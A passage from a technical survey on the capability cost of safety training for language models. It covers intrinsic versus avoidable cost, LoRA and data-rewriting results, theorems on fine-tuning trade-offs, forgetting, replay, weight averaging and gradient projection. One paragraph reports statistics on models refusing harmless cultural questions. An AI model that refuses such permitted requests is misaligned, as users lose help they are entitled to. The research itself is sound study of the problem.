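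$$L_{\text{main}}(\hat\theta) - M^* = \underbrace{m(s) - M^*}_{\text{intrinsic cost}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{main}}(\hat\theta) - m(s)}_{\text{set-up cost}}.$$

The split is exact, because $m(s)$ cancels, and neither part can be negative. In the example with one parameter, suppose an oversized step on the safety loss moves the model from $x=1$ to $x=-2$, where the safety loss is 1 and the main loss is 9. At $x=0$ the safety loss is also 1, but the main loss is only 1, so 1 of the total cost of 9 is intrinsic and 8 is set-up cost. More training on the safety loss alone would bring the model back to $x=-1$ and lower the main loss to 4, all of it intrinsic at the new, stricter safety level.

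Papers usually report the alignment tax relative to the model before safety training. That model was already above $M^*$, so a tax of zero doesn't rule out an intrinsic cost. The set-up cost includes any ordinary undertraining from before the safety work began, so a large set-up cost isn't always caused by the safety procedure.

### Evidence works in one direction

Nobody can compute $m(s)$ for a large network, but any trained model gives an upper limit on it. If one model is at least as safe as another and has a lower main loss, the difference between their main losses was avoidable. Failing to find a better model proves much less, since another method might succeed. Proving that a cost is intrinsic requires an argument that covers every model in the class.

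*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* makes an unusually clean comparison between two versions of R1-ACT, a dataset of safety examples with structured reasoning. It trains s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model that Huang and colleagues used, on either the original dataset or a version in which s1.1-7B had first rewritten the reasoning and answers in its own words.

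| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Average safety rate | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| R1-ACT, original text | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten text | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

The safety rate averages three sets of harmful prompts, and the two trained models have the same score on each. Plain training lowered reasoning accuracy by 36.7 percentage points. Training on the rewritten data avoided 21.2 points of that loss, so at least that much was avoidable. Whether the other 15.5 points were avoidable is unknown. The recovery was larger for DirectRefusal, but that result is less clear because the safety rate also fell, from 99.5% to 96.3%.

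Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, recovered more of the lost ability. They trained three reasoning models, of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but less accurate in mathematics, science and programming. A LoRA correction of rank 1, the lowest possible, made them about equally safe and kept their accuracy close to the original, with slight drops such as the 14-billion-parameter model's in programming. Adding the correction $BA$ to the weight matrix $W$ gives a matrix of the same size, so full fine-tuning could also have reached any of the LoRA models. Most of the accuracy loss in full fine-tuning therefore came from the training set-up, at least at the level of safety measured by these tests, which did not include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

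LoRA was no longer effective when Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied it to a model tuned to follow instructions. Their explanation is that instruction following is a lower-dimensional skill than reasoning. That may be right, but the failure of one method does not show that the safety cost is intrinsic for such models.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes the loss of safety in models fine-tuned on harmless data to poor optimisation choices rather than an inherent trade-off. Better settings for the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps reduced the rate of unsafe responses below the original 16%.

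### Model class, data and metric

An intrinsic cost is always relative to a class of models. Enlarging the class can lower both $m(s)$ and $M^*$, so the cost, which is their difference, can rise or fall. For example, a crude model that never learned to reproduce harmful text loses no language-modelling performance when a developer forbids that text.

Measurements by model size do not settle whether a safety cost is intrinsic. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proposes measuring how much ability each model loses when trained to the same fixed safety level. This is the right comparison, but he found no earlier work that had directly measured how that loss changes with model size. The older studies he reviewed reported that human-feedback training reduced ability in models below about 10 billion parameters and improved it at 13 and 52 billion. Most such comparisons cover two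 to five model sizes, and papers define the safety level differently.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured over-refusal on questions about culture in 16 countries. Instruction-tuned models declined 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones. Across 17 models, the gap between the two rates was barely correlated with model size (0.17), but within two model families it grew with each stage of training. This suggests that over-refusal depends more on the training recipe than on size, though refusal rates don't measure the main loss.

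The intrinsic cost depends partly on the data, because the main loss is an average over a body of text. If developers remove harmful passages from that text, a model no longer has to reproduce them to reach the lowest possible main loss, so part of the cost disappears without any change to the model.

Changing the safety metric can change the answer just as much. In the table above, the R1-ACT models look almost perfectly safe on three test sets but give harmful answers to 40% of the questions in BeaverTails, which uses a different automatic judge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions incoherently. A classifier may count such an answer as harmless even though the model has not learned to refuse. The same paper tested SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA designed to preserve safety. On two Llama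 models, SafeLoRA improved safety but lowered accuracy, which could be a trade-off. On a Qwen model trained on science questions, it did worse than plain LoRA on both.

### Incompatible targets

One kind of intrinsic cost follows directly from the definition of the next-token loss. Suppose that in a certain context, 20% of the continuations in the training data are harmful, and that a safety rule allows the model to give harmful continuations a total probability of only 1%. Without the rule, the best model would match the data. With it, the best model gives every harmful continuation a twentieth of its former probability and scales up the harmless ones from a total of 80% to 99%. The loss on that context rises by

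$$0.2\,\ln\frac{0.20}{0.01} + 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.99} \approx 0.60 - 0.17 = 0.43 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. If the rule allows only 0.1%, the rise is 0.88 nats. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.46, so a rule that forbids harmful continuations completely would make the loss infinite.

No optimiser, dataset order, weighting or larger model can avoid this increase in the main loss. The calculation proves this because it covers every possible probability distribution, which experiments cannot do. But the increase is confined to the contexts in question. If they make up one in 10,000 contexts, the average main loss rises by about 0.00004 nats.

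The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, classified 3 million web pages and found that between 2.1% and 4.1% of the text was toxic, a category that covers hate, sexual exploitation, disinformation, crime and self-harm. If the calculation applied to every word in 4.1% of all text, the average rise would be about 0.018 nats. This is a useful upper figure for the example, but it is far too high as an estimate, because most words on a toxic page are ordinary words with no harmless alternative to choose. Refusal training also deals mainly with requests to an assistant, which are rare in web text.

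### Could this explain lower mathematics scores?

The calculation gives no reason to expect any loss of mathematical ability, because the best constrained model changes its predictions only in the affected contexts and leaves its predictions about algebra unchanged. But a real network might spread the damage through its shared parameters, so it is worth asking how much mathematical ability could be lost with a rise of 0.00004 nats.

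*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As pretraining loss fell from 1.8 to 1.62 nats, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 35.9% to 54.6%, or about one percentage point per 0.01 nats. At this rate, a difference of 0.00004 nats would change accuracy by 0.004 points, far too little to detect, and even the exaggerated figure of 0.018 nats would change it by less than 2 points. By comparison, DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's score on MATH500 by nearly 43 points. The rate gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the tests differ and Yuan and colleagues warn that losses from models with different data and tokenisers are not strictly comparable.

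Newer work doesn't suggest a much steeper relation. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), small models whose losses differed by 0.05 nats differed by only 1 to 2 points in average accuracy on five tests, none of them mathematical. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of different sizes and training strategies fall on a single curve of benchmark performance against loss. For GSM8K, it measured how well each model predicts the correct solution, because small models solve almost none of the problems.

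*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the model with the lower pretraining loss was sometimes worse at step-by-step reasoning after fine-tuning. Average loss is therefore an imperfect guide to reasoning. A procedure could ruin a model's mathematical ability while hardly changing its loss on general text, for instance by teaching it to stop thinking early. But that kind of damage does not come from harmful continuations in the data, so incompatible targets do not explain the large drops in mathematics. The cause must be either a shortage of capacity in the network, which would make the safety cost intrinsic to that class of models, or something in the set-up. The rank-1 LoRA result is strong evidence that the set-up is the cause.

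### A computable limit for reward training

For one version of the problem, researchers can estimate the best possible trade-off and see how far real methods fall short of it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study training that raises a reward while a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point $\pi_0$. The optimal model $\pi^*$ is already known: it multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. They prove that its gain in average reward is exactly

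$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi^*)\big].$$

Using the numbers from the previous example, suppose a harmless response earns a reward of 1, a harmful one earns 0, and the starting model is harmful 20% of the time. With $\beta$ at about 0.31, the optimal model is harmful 1% of the time. The two KL terms are 0.18 and 0.43. Multiplying their sum by $\beta$ gives 0.19, which equals the rise in average reward from 0.80 to 0.99.

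The 0.43 is the same increase in log-loss as before. The other term, 0.18, is the KL penalty used in training. As the safety rule gets stricter, the log-loss grows without limit, but the KL penalty never exceeds 0.22 in this example. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that the main loss is small, even on the prompts where developers measure the divergence.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the limit from the starting model's own responses, before any training. They did this for safety with the Zephyr-7B assistant and for summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model. They then compared the limit with PPO, DPO and GRPO, taking the best run from an extensive search over settings. All three stayed well below the best achievable reward at every KL value tested. Best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to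 the limit throughout.

At a fixed KL divergence, PPO, DPO and GRPO achieve less reward than the limit allows, and this shortfall seems to come from the training set-up. Some of it may be unavoidable, though, because the limit applies to all probability distributions, including ones that no network of that size can represent. Best-of-N needed almost 10,000 responses per question to approach the limit at high KL values, so it does not show that a single model answering once could do as well. The experiments measured divergence only on safety and summarisation prompts, so they do not show how performance on mathematics was affected.

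### Theorems about fine-tuning a safe model

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, offer the most direct theory of the trade-off. They consider a developer who wants to fine-tune a safe model for a task without losing its safety. The original safety data may no longer be available, so the developer uses substitute data. The theory covers two strategies: adding the loss on the substitute data to the task loss with weight $\lambda$, and keeping the parameters close to those of the safe model.

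For both strategies, two gaps measure how far the fine-tuned model is from ideal. The safety gap is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss any probability distribution could have on that data. The capability gap is the same quantity for the task data, so the task loss is the main loss here.

**Theorem 1** limits the safety gap under the weighted sum. It assumes that training finds an exact minimum of the sum, that log-probabilities are bounded, and that the model class can represent each target distribution. The second assumption is written as an upper bound, which every model satisfies because log-probabilities are never positive, but the proof needs a lower bound, so that no response has a probability too close to zero. Under these assumptions, the safety gap is at most the sum of a term proportional to $1/\lambda$ and terms that measure how much the substitute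 prompts and answers differ from the originals. With perfect substitute data, a large enough $\lambda$ closes the gap, which is unsurprising because a very large weight makes the task almost irrelevant.

**Theorem 2** limits the capability gap under the same assumptions:

$$G_{\text{task}} \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat D(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

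Here $\hat D(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$ in the substitute safety data, and $\hat\mu(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are its safety and task targets. Only prompts that occur in both datasets contribute to the bound. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero and the safety loss does not worsen task performance.

That conclusion is stronger than the stated assumptions allow. The proof compares the trained model with a hybrid that gives the task answer on every task prompt and the safety answer on all others. This comparison works only if a single setting of the parameters can produce the hybrid, but the stated assumption is only that the model class can represent each target separately.

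A small counterexample shows that the difference matters. Suppose a model has one parameter, which sets the same probability of refusal for every prompt. The task data has one prompt, with a target refusal rate of 10%, and the safety data has a different prompt, with a target of 90%. The model can meet either target, and no prompt occurs in both datasets, so the bound in Theorem 2 is zero. But with $\lambda=1$, a refusal rate of 50% minimizes the weighted sum and leaves a capability gap of 0.37 nats. Assuming that the class contains the hybrid would make the theorem correct, but it would also rule out the interference through shared parameters that gradient conflict is supposed to measure.

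Theorem 2 is also only an upper bound, and it can be very loose, so a positive value does not prove that overlap necessarily reduces capability. Suppose the two datasets consist of the same single prompt, with a harmful share of 20% in the task target and 1% in the safety target. For a fully flexible model, the true capability gap at $\lambda=1$ is 0.04 nats, and the bound is 0.18. At $\lambda=10$, the true gap is 0.24 and the bound is 1.81. The bound grows in proportion to $\lambda$, while the true gap never exceeds 0.43. The log-loss calculation above, not this theorem, proves that incompatible targets on the same prompt reduce capability.

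Theorem 3 covers fine-tuning that keeps the parameters within a distance $\epsilon$ of the safe model. It assumes that within this distance the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of movement, so the safety gap can grow by at most $L_s\,\epsilon$. This bound follows almost immediately from the assumption and holds for every model within the distance, however it was trained. The bound's usefulness in practice depends on $L_s$, which may be very large if the safety loss is steep in a few directions.

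Theorem 4 gives a lower bound on how much the task improves under the same restriction. If the curvature of the task loss is at most $L'$ near the safe model, and $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at the safe model, the capability gap falls by at least $\|g\|^2/(2L')$. The proof uses a single gradient step of length $\|g\|/L'$, which the best model within the allowed distance $\epsilon$ must at least match. This holds only if $\epsilon$ is at least $\|g\|/L'$, a condition the theorem omits. For example, with a gradient of length 2 and a curvature of 4, the step has length 0.5 and the bound is 0.5. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a loss with exactly that gradient and curvature can improve by only 0.18.

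The four theorems describe circumstances in which a fine-tuned model is guaranteed to be reasonably safe or capable. None of them establishes a fundamental trade-off, which would require a lower bound showing that every model with a given level of safety must lose at least a certain amount of ability. The first two theorems also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the weighted sum, so they don't account for the effects of learning rate, data order or early stopping.

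### The Llama 2 experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They first trained the whole base model on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated the result as the aligned model. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on other datasets and used 20,000 examples from each to calculate the gaps.

One test of Theorem 1 varied the substitute data. Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT-4 contain the same prompts, but an older OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca. At every positive $\lambda$, Alpaca-GPT-4 preserved performance on Orca better than Alpaca did, and Orca itself preserved it best. Since the two Alpaca datasets share their prompts, the difference between their results is good evidence that the similarity of the answers to Orca's matters.

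For Theorem 2, Chen and colleagues used Orca as the substitute data, fine-tuned on several tasks and varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Lower task loss came with higher loss on Orca. The capability gap was smallest for Commitpackft, a dataset of code changes, and larger for Alpaca, whose general instructions resemble Orca's. They attribute this to code overlapping less with general text. When they restricted the distance from the aligned model instead of adding the Orca loss, the Orca loss stayed low but the capability gap was larger.

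These curves show the trade-offs that one LoRA procedure reached, not the Pareto front, and a better procedure might reach points below them. The overlap explanation also does not quite match the theorem, which counts only prompts that are identical in both datasets. Two collections of long instructions probably share very few identical prompts, so the bound should be close to zero for Alpaca as well as for code. The measured difference more plausibly comes from prompts that are similar but not identical, through the overlap between their Jacobians, which the theorem leaves out. Code also differs from general instructions in difficulty and in how well Llama 2 had already learned it.

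The most serious limitation is that the experiments use Orca rather than safety data. Orca's instructions cover tasks such as summarising and reasoning, and its answers are meant to be helpful. The experiments therefore measure how well a model keeps one set of helpful answers while learning another. Refusal training may behave differently, because it teaches the model to treat similar-looking prompts in opposite ways.

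*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) used real safety data, and its tests included Google's Gemma 2 models (2B and 9B). Safety lasted longer when the safety data was less similar to the data used for later fine-tuning. This supports the general idea that similarity causes interference, but it concerns the safety a model loses when it is later trained on a task, not the ability it loses when it is made safe.

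## Costs that come from training in stages

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and each stage uses gradients only from its own loss, so no gradient corrects damage to skills learned earlier. Researchers call this loss of skills catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even when one setting of the parameters would satisfy every loss.

### How a later stage undoes an earlier one

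The two-parameter example from the previous section, with main loss $(x+y-1)^2$ and safety loss $(x+2y)^2$, shows how this happens. Suppose pretraining has brought the model to (0, 1), where the main loss is zero and the safety loss is 4. Training on the safety loss alone then moves the model in a straight line to (−0.4, 0.2), where the safety loss is zero but the main loss has risen to 1.44. All of that rise is set-up cost, because both losses are zero at (2, −1).

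The main gradient grew from zero to (−2.4, −2.4) during the safety stage, but it played no part in the updates.

Going back to the main loss doesn't solve the problem, because a second main stage takes the model to (0.2, 0.8), where the main loss is zero again but the safety loss is back up to 3.24. After each full round, the safety loss is 81% of what it was at the end of the previous main stage, so it takes 22 rounds to get below 1% of the original value. Gradient descent on the sum of the two losses moves toward (2, −1) instead.

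### A gap that longer training does not close

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for SFT and DPO in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. Their SFT loss, on general instructions, corresponds to the main loss here. Their DPO loss corresponds loosely to the safety loss, because the preference data covers helpfulness as well as harm.

They illustrate the problem with a toy model that has two parameters, one SFT example and one preference pair. Some parameter settings give low values of both losses. Fernando and colleagues trained the toy on DPO and then on SFT, for up to 10,000 passes each, stopping a stage early if its loss fell to 0.05. The model moved from one low-loss region to the other, missed the area where they overlap, and ended far from the best combination. (The features listed in the appendix would give gradients that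 agree, so the list is probably misprinted, but the quadratic example above fails in the same way.)

They also prove a theorem about the gap between the sequentially trained model $\hat\theta$ and the best weighted sum. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on the DPO loss, the gap is

$$w L_{\text{DPO}}(\hat\theta) + (1-w) L_{\text{SFT}}(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta \big[ w L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-w) L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) \big].$$

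The theorem states that for some data, whatever the value of $w$, the expected gap stays above a positive constant when both stages run for the same large number of steps.

"For some data" means that a single bad example is enough to prove the theorem. It leaves open how common such data is, and on other data sequential training may work perfectly well. The example in the proof has one parameter $\theta$ and the losses

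$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \ln\!\big(1+e^{5+\theta/2}\big), \qquad L_{\text{SFT}} = \ln\!\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big).$$

DPO always pushes $\theta$ down and SFT always pushes it up. With equal weights, the best compromise is $\theta=-5$, where each loss is 2.58. Sequential training takes $\theta$ below −10 in the DPO stage and brings it back to 0 or higher in the SFT stage. At 0, the DPO loss is 5.01 and the SFT loss is 0.69, for an average of 2.85. Further SFT steps raise the average.

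In this example, unlike the toy with a shared optimum, any change in $\theta$ lowers one loss and raises the other, so every value of $\theta$ is Pareto-optimal, including the one where sequential training ends. By the definitions in the previous section, the example's set-up cost is therefore zero. The theorem shows that sequential training can end at the wrong balance between two losses, which is weaker than showing that it wastes ability. Stopping the SFT stage as $\theta$ passed −5 would have closed the gap here, but no stopping time would have done so in the quadratic example, because the path there never goes near (2, −1).

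### Alternating between the losses

The obvious remedy is to train on the weighted sum of the losses, but each step then takes more computation and memory, because it has to process both kinds of data and store intermediate results for both losses. Fernando and colleagues propose two algorithms that reduce these demands by using one loss per step.

At each step, ALRIGHT draws a preference pair and takes a DPO step with probability $w$, and otherwise draws an instruction example and takes an SFT step. Its updates match those of the weighted sum on average, with some added noise. Fernando and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the expected gap is at most proportional to $\ln T/\sqrt{T}$, for any $w$ and any data with bounded features. The proof requires both losses to be convex. They are convex in the simplified model, where the scores for each answer are linear in the parameters, as they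 are when a developer trains only a network's last layer, but not when training changes the whole network.

To choose which loss to train on next, MAXRIGHT computes the DPO and SFT losses on the current data and subtracts from each the lowest value that a separate training run achieved. It multiplies the DPO difference by $w$ and the SFT difference by $1-w$, then takes a step on the loss with the larger result. With equal weights, if the DPO loss is 0.3 above its lowest value and the SFT loss is 0.1 above, the next step is a DPO step.

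To save time, a version of MAXRIGHT recomputes both losses only every ten steps. In between, it updates the stored value for the loss it is training and reuses the old value for the other. When Fernando and colleagues lengthened the interval to 1,000 steps, the long runs on one loss brought back the problem of training in stages: the model swung back and forth between the losses and ended far from the best combination of the two.

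### Results on Pythia and Llama

Fernando and colleagues tested the algorithms with LoRA on Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B. On Pythia, DPO followed by SFT produced models that favoured the SFT loss, even with five times as many passes over the DPO data. Reversing the order favoured DPO. At every weighting, MAXRIGHT came closer to the best values of both losses than DPO followed by SFT did.

The sequential runs for Llama started with SFT. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, followed by the win rate, which is how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's answer to the reference answer in the preference data. Both are percentages.

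| Training | Mostly SFT | Equal weights | Mostly DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 / 57.2 | 72.8 / 65.6 | 72.7 / 59.4 |
| Weighted sum | 73.5 / 81.9 | 73.4 / 84.2 | 72.3 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 88.3 | 72.7 / 85.8 | 75.5 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 86.6 | 73.4 / 86.1 | 74.2 / 83.8 |

All the joint methods raised the win rate by 19 to 31 points. The MMLU results are mixed, although Fernando and colleagues describe their algorithms as consistently better. ALRIGHT scored 2.8 points higher than sequential training in one column and slightly lower in another, and MAXRIGHT scored 0.8 points lower in the first. These results provide little evidence that training in stages reduced the model's general knowledge.

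Forgetting the preference data can't explain the sequential models' low win rates, because they did DPO last. They more likely forgot what they learned in the SFT stage. Its data included detailed answers written by GPT-4, which a GPT-4 judge tends to like. When asked what goes in a tackle box, one sequentially trained model began its answer with "Lures for fish. And stuff." None of these tests measured refusal of harmful requests.

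The weighted sum took up to 58% longer than sequential training on Llama and over 50% longer on Pythia. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added very little time, and in some runs they finished sooner than sequential training. The comparison somewhat favors them, because the joint methods could stop once they reached a target and the sequential runs could not. MAXRIGHT also needs two separate runs to find the best value of each loss, though a developer can reuse those values at every weighting.

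### Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning

Replay, which mixes earlier data into later training, is an older way to keep a stage from erasing what the model learned in previous ones. Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT in 2022, adding pretraining gradients to the reward gradients. The table gives their results for the 175-billion-parameter models on prompts that included worked examples. SQuAD and DROP scores measure overlap with the correct answer, translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation, and HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct answers.

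| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing reversed the entire decline on SQuAD and about three quarters of the decline on DROP and translation. Labellers liked the mixed models about as much as the others, so most of the damage on these three tests came from the training set-up.

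The recovery was less complete without worked examples in the prompt. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model trained with plain reinforcement learning scored 13.1, and the mixed version scored 15.2. The model with SFT alone scored 15.8, which suggests that much of this loss came from the SFT stage and that adding pretraining text afterwards did not repair it.

Replay also takes time. Ouyang and colleagues chose a ratio of pretraining data to reinforcement learning data that doubled the training time. With half as much pretraining data, the loss on pretraining text often kept rising during the run. Still, the full run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. Doubling the length of the mixed training for the 1.3-billion-parameter model lowered its scores on DROP and SQuAD from above GPT-3's to slightly below, so replay at this level slowed the forgetting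 but did not stop it.

### What a KL penalty protects

Ouyang and colleagues raised the coefficient of the KL penalty to 2.0, a hundred times the default, but even this did not restore InstructGPT's scores on DROP and SQuAD. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 instead of from the fine-tuned model made little difference.

Suppose that a model's tendency to refuse on the reinforcement learning prompts is $a+b$, and that $b$ also affects how it translates French. Both parameters start at zero, and the reward is highest when $a+b=2$. The reward gradient is the same for both, so training moves the model to (1, 1) and shifts its translations by 1. The setting (2, 0) would have earned the same reward without changing the translations. The KL penalty is also the same at both settings, because it depends only on the outputs for the training prompts, which are identical.

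Strengthening the penalty until it halves the change leaves the model at (0.5, 0.5), which halves both the damage to translation and the improvement in refusal. Adding French text to the training penalises changes in $b$ itself and leads to (2, 0), with the full improvement and no damage.

A KL penalty helps only indirectly on prompts where the developer doesn't compute it, by making the whole update smaller. The frozen reference model in DPO has the same limitation, and Fernando and colleagues argue that it cannot prevent forgetting when the SFT and preference data differ. A developer could compute the penalty on general text as well, but that would be a form of replay. The developer could also project the update away from directions that matter for general text.

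### Averaging the weights

A developer without the old data can still use the old model. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) averaged a model's parameters from before and after preference training, in adjustable proportions. Their main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data is public. For the preference training, they generated 32 answers to each prompt with the model, kept the one with the highest reward, fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension.

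Averaging, early stopping, LoRA, penalties on parameter changes and several other methods all reduced both the tax and the reward, but averaging offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also did much better than a KL penalty in tests with PPO.

The comparison with replay was closer. Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much pretraining data as preference data. Replay was better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense questions and translation. They attribute the worse results to some skills being barely represented in the 400 million replayed tokens, which were only about 0.03% of the pretraining data.

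The quadratic example shows why averaging can work. Halfway between (0, 1) and (−0.4, 0.2), the main loss is 0.36 instead of 1.44, and the safety loss is 1 instead of the original 4. The averaged model avoids 75% of the damage and keeps 75% of the safety improvement, because both losses curve upwards along the line. But (2, −1) is not on the line, so no average of the two models can reach it.

Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their analysis of a simplified classifier, two models that rely on different features for similar tasks make fewer errors when combined. They expected the benefit to be greatest in a network's early layers, where different tasks share basic features, and averaging only those layers did improve both reward and ability. They then developed a version that set the averaging proportions separately for the early, middle and late layers. On the Zephyr-7B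 assistant, it raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. Because all three measures improved at once, the original model was not on the Pareto front, and at least a little of its tax was avoidable. They acknowledge that some tax remained and leave its theoretical minimum to future work.

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) does the merging during training, combining each gradient with the parameter changes from SFT. It reports higher rewards and a lower alignment tax than averaging the weights after training.

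### How much newer models forget

Recent measurements suggest that training in stages often does less damage than the earlier studies imply. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with their earlier checkpoints on 12 public benchmarks. They followed individual questions, because an average can hide forgetting when a model loses one fact and gains another. Their measure is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. From this they subtract the share expected from lucky guesses,

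$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1},$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $k$ the number of answer options. Suppose a model scores 70% both before and after on four-option questions, but 10% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. The chance term is 3%, so the corrected forgetting is 7%, although the average has not moved.

In a survey of post-training in general, Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning. Culture and factual knowledge had more forgetting, while performance in mathematics improved. Reasoning training from a base model had a similar pattern with larger gains. Models trained heavily on a narrow range of data, such as code, were among the worst cases. Some of this measured forgetting was a failure to follow the answer format, because certain code models put their answers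 inside a program, where the scoring missed them. Harmon and colleagues conclude that sequential training does not automatically erode pretrained knowledge, but their survey does not isolate the effect of safety training.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked for damage that knowledge tests miss. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data. They then tested each model's skills, default behaviour and ability to follow instructions. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a knowledge test but lost 16.4% on multilingual tasks.

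Under matched conditions, fine-tuning on example answers reduced scores by 12.7% on average, while DPO reduced them by 2.7%. DPO could also repair some of the damage from an earlier stage. Llama models lost 13.5% in instruction following after fine-tuning on examples, but the loss shrank to 1.7% after DPO. A later stage can therefore restore a skill as well as erase one, depending on how its gradients line up with what the model has lost.

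Safety behaviour also changed. After DPO on legal data, Llama models refused unsafe requests 7.1% less. Fine-tuning on examples made Gemma models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that lacked some detail.

### Merging and general data in newer tests

Harmon and colleagues also tested weight averaging, which failed in their setting. They merged each of three 7-billion-parameter models, one specialised in code and two in reasoning, with the checkpoint it started from. For two of the three, even a small share of the earlier checkpoint made performance worse, severely in one case. The third improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate amount.

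They suggest two reasons: they merged only two checkpoints, while other studies often merge eight or more, and their checkpoints were unusually far apart. The number of checkpoints cannot explain the contrast with Lin and colleagues, who also merged two, so distance is the more plausible cause. The loss may curve gently between nearby models, as in the quadratic example, but a straight line between distant ones can cross a region where every loss is high. Preference training probably changes the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model much less than training on a huge collection of code does. Averaging may therefore suit light safety training better than heavy specialisation.

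Thede and colleagues found that merging reduced forgetting but also lost some of the improvement on legal tasks. Lowering the rank of a LoRA correction had the same effect. They call this a no-free-lunch trade-off. Their results show it for these two methods, which both limit the update as a whole. A method that protected particular skills might do better.

They also replaced the legal training data with a general instruction dataset, Tulu 3. Some skills suffered less and others more, with no consistent benefit. Tulu 3 is not the data that originally trained these models, so this does not test replay as InstructGPT used it. The original training data is usually private, as *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* points out, so mainly the company that built the model can replay it.

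## Removing conflict by projecting gradients

Replay takes extra training time and needs data that many developers don't have. Gradient projection is meant to prevent the damage to general ability. At each step, the developer removes the part of the safety gradient that would change the main loss and updates the model with the rest. A few hundred general examples can be enough to estimate that part.

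### PCGrad

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* introduced PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". When the main gradient and the safety gradient have a negative inner product, PCGrad replaces them with

$$g_s' = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_m}{\|g_m\|^2}\, g_m, \qquad g_m' = g_m - \frac{g_m \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s,$$

and follows the sum of the two. Each corrected gradient is perpendicular to the other original gradient. When the inner product is zero or positive, PCGrad adds the gradients unchanged.

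If the main gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−2, 4), their inner product is −2 and their cosine is about −0.45. The corrected safety gradient is (0, 4) and the corrected main gradient is (0.8, 0.4). The table gives the first-order change in each loss, in units of the learning rate.

| Step follows | Direction | Change in main loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both gradients | (−1, 4) | +1.0 | −18 |
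| PCGrad | (0.8, 4.4) | −0.8 | −16 |
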